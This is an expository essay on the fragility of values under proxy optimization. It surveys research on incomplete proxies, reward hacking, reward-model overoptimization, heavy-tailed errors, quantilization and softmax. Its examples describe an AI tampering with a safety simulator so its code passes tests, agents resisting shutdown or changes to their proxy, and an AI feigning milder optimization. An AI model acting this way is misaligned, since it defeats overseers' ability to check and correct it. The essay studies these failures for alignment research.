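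To see why, let u be the value of the world today. The set of feasible states that are at least this good is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From there, the robot can reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score further. The new state scores higher than every state that is at least as good as today's, so it must be worse than today's. A robot that maximizes the proxy will therefore also end up in a worse state. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if this set isn't compact for some u, they can construct an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximize while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

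In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which the harm depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. People care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and their resources limit them to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximizes happiness alone reduces beauty to its lower bound. If that bound is 0, happiness and the total are both about 4.25. If the bound is −10, happiness rises to 4.32 but the total falls to about −5.7. Lowering the bound from 0 to −10 leads the robot to give up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, because its objective doesn't include beauty. If beauty can fall to −100, the total is about −96.

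The recommendation example has no such collapse. Its resource use is a sum of squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the robot would stop at zero. The loss can be unlimited only if the robot can gain something, however little, from every further reduction in what people care about.

Neth objects that Theorem 2 doesn't show that the proxy will do any harm, because the omitted attribute may reach its lower bound too soon. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2 and can't go below 0, the robot raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. Proxies can fail badly even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, so the condition misses cases it should cover.

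Neth also describes a case in which leaving out an attribute does no harm. Suppose that x + y can't exceed 5, neither attribute can go below zero, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. The robot chooses y = 5 and x = 0, which people would also choose, because y is always the better use of resources. Y wouldn't stay the better use if it had diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, an incomplete proxy becomes dangerous when each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows. Many things people value seem to be like this. A city with no parks would probably gain more from its first park than from its fiftieth shopping centre, but a planner who counted only shopping centres would keep building them.

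### Wrong weights

A proxy can also include everything people care about but get the relative importance wrong. Suppose the recommendation system's proxy gives the four attributes weights of 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8, when all four matter equally. If the squares of the attributes still can't add up to more than 100, the maximizer chooses 5.94, 4.95, 4.95 and 3.96, in proportion to the weights. These add up to 19.8, only 1% below the best possible. Weights that are wrong by 20% do little harm here because the higher an attribute already is, the more of the limit it takes to raise it further, so the maximizer does better by raising all four than by putting everything into one.

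Now suppose that the four attributes themselves can't add up to more than 20. People could still have 5 of each. But each extra unit of revenue now always replaces one unit of another attribute and always scores more than the unit it replaces, so the maximizer puts all 20 units into revenue. It would do the same if the weight on revenue were 1.000001 and the others were 1. Soares had this kind of corner solution in mind when he compared value learning with linear programming.

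How bad that is depends on people's true utility. If it is the sum of the attributes, people lose nothing, because every way of dividing 20 units has the same sum. If it is the sum of their square roots, which gives each attribute diminishing returns, utility falls from 4√5, or 8.94, to √20, or 4.47. If it is the product, utility falls to zero. The table shows the loss compared with 5 units of each attribute, which no other allocation beats in any of these cases.

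| Limit on resources | Error in the proxy | What the maximizer chooses | Loss if utility is the sum | Loss if it is the sum of square roots | Loss if it is the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to at most 100 | Leaves out two attributes | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 29% | 41% | 100% |
| Squares add up to at most 100 | Weights of 1.2, 1, 1, 0.8 | 5.94, 4.95, 4.95, 3.96 | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Attributes add up to at most 20 | Weights of 1.2, 1, 1, 0.8 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

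Every row of the table has a perfect maximizer and a wrong objective, yet the losses range from none of the value to all of it. So maximizing a wrong objective is not enough to produce a catastrophe. The result also depends on how people's values combine and on which trade-offs the maximizer can make.

The shape of the proxy matters too. Knowing that people want some of everything would protect them better than knowing the exact weights. The proxy in the bottom row has no diminishing returns. If the designers knew that true utility is the sum of square roots but still got the weights wrong by the same amounts, the maximizer would choose about 7.06, 4.90, 4.90 and 3.14, and people would lose 1% instead of 50%.

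*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a general result about proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. The frontier is the set of states where increasing one attribute means reducing another. If the attributes are bounded, maximizing some proxy of this kind will bring true utility down to a level η or below exactly when at least one state on the frontier is that bad. In the paper's example, an AI running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Some proxies that reward both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

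The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the proxy has to be. Putting everything into revenue is on the frontier under both limits in the table. A tiny error in the weights is enough to make it the proxy's optimum under the 20-unit limit, but the proxy must be very wrong when the squares can't exceed 100.

Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that agrees with people about nearly every state of the world. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The AI scores the other three settings as people do, but gives the crash the highest score. More generally, if the world can vary continuously, then for any level of agreement short of perfect, some proxy reaches that level and still scores the worst possible state highest. The researchers prove this by adding a very thin spike to people's true values at that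 state. They acknowledge that such a proxy isn't particularly natural, and that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

### A value too many

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a correct utility function changes one symbol and gives the worst possible result. The note adds that small changes usually have small effects. Looking at how an error changes the scores the function assigns may therefore be more useful than looking at how much it changes the text.

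The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* argues that leaving out a value is much worse than adding one. In its example, a world's true utility U is the lowest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. If the programmers forget autonomy, an AI that maximizes the other 99 has no reason to provide any, so U will probably be close to zero.

Suppose instead that the programmers include all hundred components but accidentally add an extra term W, which is always between 0 and 1. Let x be the world that maximizes U + W, and y the world that maximizes U alone. Since x has the highest combined score:

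U(x) + W(x) ≥ U(y) + W(y), so U(x) ≥ U(y) − 1

W can't differ by more than 1 between the two worlds, so people lose at most one unit of utility from the mistake, which hardly matters if the best worlds are worth thousands of units. This holds for a perfect maximizer, whatever W rewards.

Commenters questioned the part about omission. One pointed out that something can be plentiful without anybody maximizing it, as carbon dioxide is, and that people may value autonomy mainly as a means to other things. The author replied that most things nobody is maximizing don't appear as by-products, and that autonomy might well be valuable in itself. Another commenter objected to using the minimum, because an AI that maximized it might refuse to improve 999 components a thousandfold if one would get 0.001% worse. This criticism seems fair, since few people's values are so strict, and using the minimum,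 like using the product, means assuming that any omission is fatal.

The claim that additions are safe also needs care, because a small addition can change which behaviour scores highest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy slightly rewards reaching an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards what people really want. In the example, the agent can score highest by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

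For example, a machine might build bridges that people value at 10 units each, finishing one every thousand days, or an average of 0.01 units a day. If the proxy also gives it 0.05 units for each day it just holds its tools, and it can't build at the same time, it will never build anything. People lose 0.01 units a day, which is less than the 0.05 that the error added, so the inequality holds even though they have lost everything the machine could have given them. An extra value is harmless only if its total effect on the score is small compared with what people stand to gain.

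### Proxies that cannot be gamed

It would be reassuring to have a proxy that could never lead an AI astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. They compare policies, meaning complete rules for how an agent behaves. Let J(π) be the reward that an agent can expect if it follows policy π. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

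J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The agent could then move from π to π′, raising its score but making things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the score can never do harm.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is also unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

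These safe cases depend on the robot having only a few policies to choose from. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Under the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, always cleaning only the attic scores 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9. But the owner values the first policy at 1 and the second at 1.9, so the proxy has become hackable.

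Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If an agent can choose any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. This is because an agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither rates every policy the same, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum are considered. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what the agent does, there is an unhackable proxy that neither rates them all the same nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

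This is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it disagrees even slightly with the true objective about which of two policies is better, whether or not any agent would ever choose either of them. Maximizing a hackable proxy can still produce the best outcome. If the kitchen is worth 3 and the robot has time to clean everything, the hackable proxy that treats the rooms equally is at its maximum when all three rooms are clean, which is exactly what the owner wants. In experiments, too, flawed proxies often go wrong, but not always. Skalse and colleagues report that Alexander Pan and colleagues optimized deliberately flawed proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

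### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim that maximizing the wrong objective leads to disaster. It considers objectives that people fix in advance and that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

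They imagine an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is to have few power outages and code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The outage count falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An AI that took random actions would probably do much less damage, because getting a software change accepted takes skill.

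Their bound on the information needed has two parts:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

Here p is the chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that it could bring about whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. A small p increases the number of bits because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify a long list of acceptable ones in case most turn out to be out of reach.

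Suppose an acceptable result is worth 0.5, maximizing a random objective would typically yield 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single acceptable future for the grid software might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of such futures.

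The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an AI that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Human values have much more pattern than that. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the result to an AI that generalizes perfectly within categories of similar outcomes, though not between them. They argue that the number of bits would still be prohibitive, but they assume that a whole category is as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. That seems unlikely for a broad category such as "the lights stay on", which a competent operator can nearly always achieve, even though nobody could bring about one exact sequence of sensor readings. The bound therefore probably overstates how much designers would have to specify, though it is hard to say by how much.

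### Correcting the objective along the way

All of these results concern an objective that nobody revises. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* argued that the way people convey values is fragile, not the values themselves. Someone who hears a 12-digit phone number once and writes it down from memory will probably get it wrong, but they probably won't if they write each digit as they hear it and let the caller correct them. MIRI's comparison of human values to a phone number is much less worrying if people can check and correct the objective in the same way.

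Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Suppose that the recommendation system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, and has to keep the last two at 6. Maximizing revenue and engagement quality then raises each to about 3.74, and the total rises from 16 to 19.5. Without the constraint, the total would fall to 14.1. But the system has to preserve things that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. Other researchers have proposed limiting how hard the system optimizes.

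Their other remedy is for people to watch the robot and update its proxy at regular intervals. At each update, they choose the attributes that currently matter most for their cost:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources that uses. In the recommendation example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. When the four attributes are at 2, 2, 6 and 6, people should put the two lowest, revenue and engagement quality, in the proxy. As these grow, their sensitivity falls, and people should change the proxy before the robot goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step increases utility if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Without a rule against waste, the robot could destroy a huge amount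 of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once.

Combining the remedies works even better. At each step, people name the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot trades one for the other while leaving everything else unchanged. In the model, this eventually leads to the best possible state, even though the robot never has a complete description of what people want. The robot maximizes a wrong objective at every step, but people replace each objective before it does much damage.

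Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not prevent people from changing its proxy. A robot that pursues only its current proxy may have a reason to prevent this, like the broom that resists being switched off. The British government could revise its 48-hour target because GPs could not stop it.

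## Does weaker optimization remove the danger?

If people can't correct a wrong objective in time, they could limit how hard a machine pursues it. A recommendation system that stopped at a fairly good score might never sacrifice all the diversity of its recommendations. Whether this helps depends on what kinds of mistakes the score contains and on how the machine would behave if it weren't optimizing at all.

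### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company interviews ten applicants who would all be equally good at a job, and hires the one with the best interview score. Even if the interviewers are right on average, they have probably overrated the winner, who likely had a lucky day. This is called the optimizer's curse. The highest-scoring option tends to be overrated, and the overestimate grows with the number of options.

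The same thing happens in best-of-n sampling, a simple way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose that an answer's score is its true value plus an error, and that both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average answer then has a true value of 0, and the winning answer does better:

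| Answers to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 12.8 |

The last column gives the KL divergence between the winning answers and the model's ordinary ones, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows logarithmically, so going from a thousand answers to a million only about doubles it.

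Half of the winner's score is luck, because true value and error vary by the same amount. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both quantities are normal, independent and average zero:

expected true value = score × Var(true value) ÷ (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, only a tenth of a score reflects true value, on average. But a higher score still means a higher expected true value. The top-scoring answer out of a million is, on average, both more overrated and better than the top-scoring answer out of ten. In this model, the optimizer's curse makes the chosen answer fall short of its score, but optimizing harder never lowers the answer's expected true value.

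The curse does more damage when some options are harder to judge than others. For example, an agent might score 500 familiar plans perfectly and 500 strange plans with errors of standard deviation 3, where true values in both groups follow a standard normal distribution. The best familiar plan would be worth about 3. The agent would instead pick the top-scoring strange plan, which would have a score of about 9.6 but a true value of only about 1. If the agent knew how unreliable its scores were, it could avoid this mistake by discounting each score according to its reliability, which would cut the strange plans' scores by nine tenths. Taking the argmax of the discounted scores would then be safe, at least with respect to this problem.

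### Measuring overoptimization

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so its answers score higher on the reward model, which is a proxy for what people want.

To measure how far developers can trust such a proxy, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people, whose judgments are expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. They then optimized language models against these proxies and checked what happened to the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, their results fit two curves:

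best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise at first and then fall. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n is therefore mild optimization in practice, because few people would pay for that many answers. Reinforcement learning can take a model much further from its starting point, since each training step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

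Luck alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under the rule above that score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies were less prone to this problem. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. That is mildly reassuring about capable optimizers, but the researchers compared only two sizes and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

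Gao and colleagues also tried a common precaution, subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In their experiments, this had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Collecting fresh human judgments during training should help more. Under some simplifying assumptions, they calculate that retraining the reward model in k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score.

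Later work extended these curves to *direct alignment* methods, which adjust a language model to fit people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. So a system can overoptimize a proxy, in this case the set of comparisons, without using an explicit score.

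Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the amount of human feedback matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy they found the best gold score that anyone could reach by choosing from up to 8,192 answers. Their theory predicts that the gain over an ordinary answer grows roughly as

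√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The experiments fit the predicted dependence on M closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm of M fit about as well as its square root. The fit was slightly looser when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons.

According to the formula, optimization beyond about log M nats brings no further benefit, and Aouad and colleagues warn that it could do harm. More feedback raises the achievable gain only slowly. Doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The theory assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, and the experiments reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a new model, so a model that learns new ways to score well on its proxy without serving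 the true values could behave differently.

Besides limiting optimization, another remedy is to change the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes one trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Language models that optimized this reward greedily, with no KL penalty, did better than those trained with one, whereas the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model. Hard optimization seems much less dangerous when a score's mistakes are mostly underestimates, because underrating an option does not make an optimizer more likely to choose it.

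### Rare answers with enormous scores

Normal distributions have light tails, so extreme values are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of stock market returns, the chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, limiting the KL divergence may not help at all.

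Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t². The original language model then produces an answer with a score above a million once in a trillion attempts. Suppose a new model produces one once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average score is higher by more than 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02 nats. Another model might produce answers with scores above a trillion once in a million attempts. That would raise the average by more than a million, with a KL divergence of about 0.00004 nats. A model can raise the average by any amount in this way while keeping the divergence as small as we like. If scores were normally distributed, raising the average by 1,000 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of at least 500,000 nats.

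The new models' true value is almost the same as the original's, because they nearly always give the same answers. Kwa and his coauthors call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the catastrophe is only that a large apparent improvement adds almost no true value. Their result assumes that true value has light tails, so it doesn't cover a rare answer that does enormous harm. If one of those one-in-a-thousand answers could start a war, a model could be dangerous even with a small KL divergence from the original.

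The paper's other main result is much more encouraging. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit, so developers should optimize harder.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with the larger one. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's rewards for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would wrongly give a very high reward. If a chatbot gave the best text from this search as its response 1% of the time, it would diverge from its original behaviour by 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by less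 than 0.03. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so they couldn't rule out a much better exploit.

Even light-tailed errors are safe only if they are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they aren't. In their counterexample, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Options worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. An option with no error can score 8 only if its true value is eight standard deviations above average. An option worth close to 1 needs an error of about 7, or three and a half standard deviations, which is far more likely. So when the required score is high enough, nearly all the options that qualify are worth no more than 1.

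This kind of dependence would also explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. Text that exploits a reward model may have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF has worked so far.

Other penalties work better with heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case and can penalize large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. Raising the chance of an answer from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds 0.02 nats of KL divergence but 13.8 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite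 for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on a reward model, using Rényi divergence also kept the proxy closer to the gold score than a KL penalty did.

### Settling for good enough

A different approach is to change the rule for choosing so that the agent accepts any option whose score passes some threshold. Such an agent is called a satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. Bostrom's paperclip maker would not need better counting machines if its threshold were 99.9% confidence that it had made ten paperclips.

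But building the counting machines would also pass the threshold, and the rule gives a satisficer no reason to prefer the modest plan. It could even build another AI to maximize the same score, since that would very reliably pass. The title of Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post "Satisficers want to become maximisers", listed in *Mild Optimization*, an index of posts on LessWrong, expresses this worry. A high threshold also brings back the problem of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random from the options above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average true value of its choices falls to that of an ordinary option as the threshold rises.

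Jessica Taylor proposed a rule with a stronger guarantee, called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to a range of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, in proportion to the base probabilities. If the base distribution describes a person's actions and q = 0.01, the quantilizer acts as that person would in the highest-scoring 1% of cases.

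This rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any kind of harm, including harms that nobody thought to measure:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm from the base distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's proposal, gives the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million ordinary trading strategies would cause a crash, and these are the most profitable. A maximizer would certainly choose one of them, while a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would do so at most one time in a thousand.

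Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it is at most n times as likely to return a given answer as the model is to write that answer in a single sample. In the example with normal errors, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 gets an average true value of about 2.4, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000 answers. Developers who use best-of-n sampling are therefore using something very close to a quantilizer.

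The guarantee is weaker over a long series of decisions. If an agent makes a hundred decisions with q = 0.1 and each can cause separate harm, the total expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. But if a disaster requires a particular sequence of a hundred decisions, the agent could make that sequence 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

### How much optimization can a score support?

Taylor's bound doesn't determine what q should be. In January 2023, the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen suggested in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that an agent should calculate q from how reliable its knowledge of human values is. Developers can estimate that reliability for ordinary behaviour by testing the agent's value judgments on examples held out from its training.

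A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the agent scores plans from 0 to 1, the scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly over that range, and their average error is at most ε. In the worst case, all the error is in the plans that the agent might pick, so the average error among the top fraction q could be as large as ε/q. Those plans have an average score of 1 − q/2, which gives a guarantee:

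true value ≥ 1 − q/2 − ε/q

The best choice of q is √(2ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent should sample from the top 14% of plans, and the true value of its choice will average at least 0.86. If ε is 0.0001, it should sample from the top 1.4%, which raises the guarantee to 0.986. A maximizer gets no useful guarantee in either case, because the plan it ranks highest might be one of the few it has completely misjudged.

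This makes the "value target" bigger. The agent's account of human values has to be accurate on average for ordinary plans, but it can be badly wrong about bizarre ones that the agent will probably never choose. If values are fragile only under extreme optimization, such an agent could have somewhat wrong values and still do well. Gillen acknowledged several gaps, including that the bound helps little in situations the base distribution never covers, and that a quantilizer might build a maximizer as its successor. An AI could also learn to pretend to optimize more gently than it does. Gillen has since said that most of his writing from before mid-2023 doesn't reflect his current views about how difficult alignment is.

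Marklund and colleagues, who argued that a very capable maximizer needs an enormously detailed objective, reach a similar conclusion about weaker optimization. They imagine an agent that maximizes its proxy minus a penalty for departing from safe but uninformed behavior. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit makes the agent better than no agent at all, if the optimization is weak enough. The researchers call this Goldilocks' Law. It gives designers no way to recognize when the optimization has become too strong.

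### Safe starting points and harder rivals

All of these methods depend on the base distribution of actions they start from. If 1% of the ways in which people try to get rich involve fraud, and fraud pays best, then a quantilizer with q = 0.01 commits fraud every time. The bound still holds, but it allows a 100-fold increase in a 1% risk, which leaves no protection. A base of completely random actions would avoid human vices, but nearly all random actions achieve nothing, so the agent would need a tiny q to accomplish anything.

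The same difficulty arises when people want an AI to do what humans can't. A person might have one chance in 10³⁰ of stumbling on the design for a revolutionary drug. A quantilizer that imitates people would need a q of about 10⁻³⁰ to find the design reliably. At that setting, the bound would allow a disaster that was equally unlikely for a person to cause to become certain. Mild optimization therefore offers the most protection for work that people could nearly do themselves.

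Competition is another problem. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, argued in an online discussion that an AI that doesn't at least approximate argmax (choosing the highest-scoring option) would lose to one that does, if both started with equal capabilities and resources. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who thinks agents needn't be built to maximize a score, replied that argmax wastes effort because an agent that considers every possible plan has to guard against plans that would exploit flaws in its own judgment.

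Turner is right about exhaustive search, but a mild optimizer's most likely competitor is an AI that optimizes somewhat harder. Whether the extra optimization gives that AI an advantage depends on how well its score measures what its owner wants. A company that trains a chatbot on a small number of human comparisons gains nothing by optimizing beyond what the data can support. But a trading firm can measure its profits exactly, and other people would bear much of the losses from a crash. The pressure to abandon mild optimization is probably strongest in cases like this, where the score captures what the owner wants but leaves out what matters to everyone else.

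### Does softmax make small errors wash out?

Softmax is a common alternative to argmax. It chooses an option at random with probability proportional to exp(score ÷ T), so options with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. At a high temperature T, all options are almost equally likely, and as T approaches zero, softmax turns into argmax. Developers can also apply softmax to best-of-n by drawing from the n answers in this way instead of always taking the one with the highest score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses this method.

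In the same online discussion, another commenter claimed that many standard arguments about AI risk rest on a mistaken picture of planning. The commenter argued that predictions become less certain the further ahead an agent plans, so an agent that took the argmax of its long-range estimates would mostly select for noise. A competent planner would instead use something more like softmax, and its plans would converge on "empowerment", roughly the ability to influence what happens later. Because this convergence would happen with any utility function, the commenter expected the effects of small errors in the function to fade instead of growing.

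Dai didn't see why softmax would change the argument. Suppose an AI with a flawed utility function is ordered to shut down. If it estimates that staying on is far better and selects its action by softmax, it will almost always stay on. With a gap of 10 between the two scores and a temperature of 1, the probability of staying on is 0.99995.

The commenter is right that uncertainty should shrink the differences between plans. If only a tenth of an estimated gap of 10 is likely to be real, the agent should treat it as a gap of 1, and softmax would then choose the better-looking plan only 73% of the time. Two agents with slightly different values might also take the same early steps, such as earning money or learning more about the world, but their values would matter again once they used the power they had gained. An agent that seeks influence also has a clear reason to avoid being switched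 off, however uncertain it is about the distant future, which could make a small error in its values harder to correct.

Dai's reply shows that softmax offers little protection when the score gap is large compared with the temperature. It doesn't show that gaps will be large, and the calculation assumes only two options. With a billion other options, each scoring 10 points lower, softmax would choose the top one only about 0.002% of the time.

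The starting point matters here too. A model that maximizes its reward minus a KL penalty follows a version of softmax that begins from the original model's probabilities. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the odds between any two outputs:

new odds = original odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty and acts as the temperature. Suppose the original model is a million times as likely to accept a shutdown order as to resist it, and β is 1. If the reward for resisting is higher by 10, the trained model resists about 2% of the time. It would resist 99.995% of the time if the two options had started out equally likely. With a gap of 20, the trained model resists 99.8% of the time despite the original model's strong tendency to accept.

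## Must an agent's own values be exact if it does not maximize a score?

Satisficers, quantilizers and softmax agents all choose plans for their scores, and differ from a maximizer only in how hard they pursue a high one. Alex Turner objects to pursuing a score at all. In a series of essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he argues that an agent whose goal is to find highly rated plans needs a rating that never gives a bad plan a high score, and that nobody will ever produce one. He thinks an agent that cares about things in the world, as people do, doesn't need such a rating, so its values could be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster.

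### Two children

Turner starts from a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the designers want diamonds, the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield, and training makes the actor want only to find plans that the grader rates highly. Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer if its main or only aim is a high score from some evaluation of its plans.

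The definition concerns what the agent wants once it is trained, so an agent doesn't count as a grader-optimizer just because it learned from graded examples. The grader can be the agent's own estimate of expected utility, or its best guess at what a wise person would think of the plan, as well as a physical device that the agent could tamper with. An agent can also grade plans without being a grader-optimizer. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using a grader, but his goal is to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

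His main illustration is a boy who keeps getting into trouble at school. The boy's mother wants him to work hard and behave well, and Turner imagines that she can choose what he cares about. In one version, "value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well, while in the other, "evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate his plans and picks the one with the highest rating.

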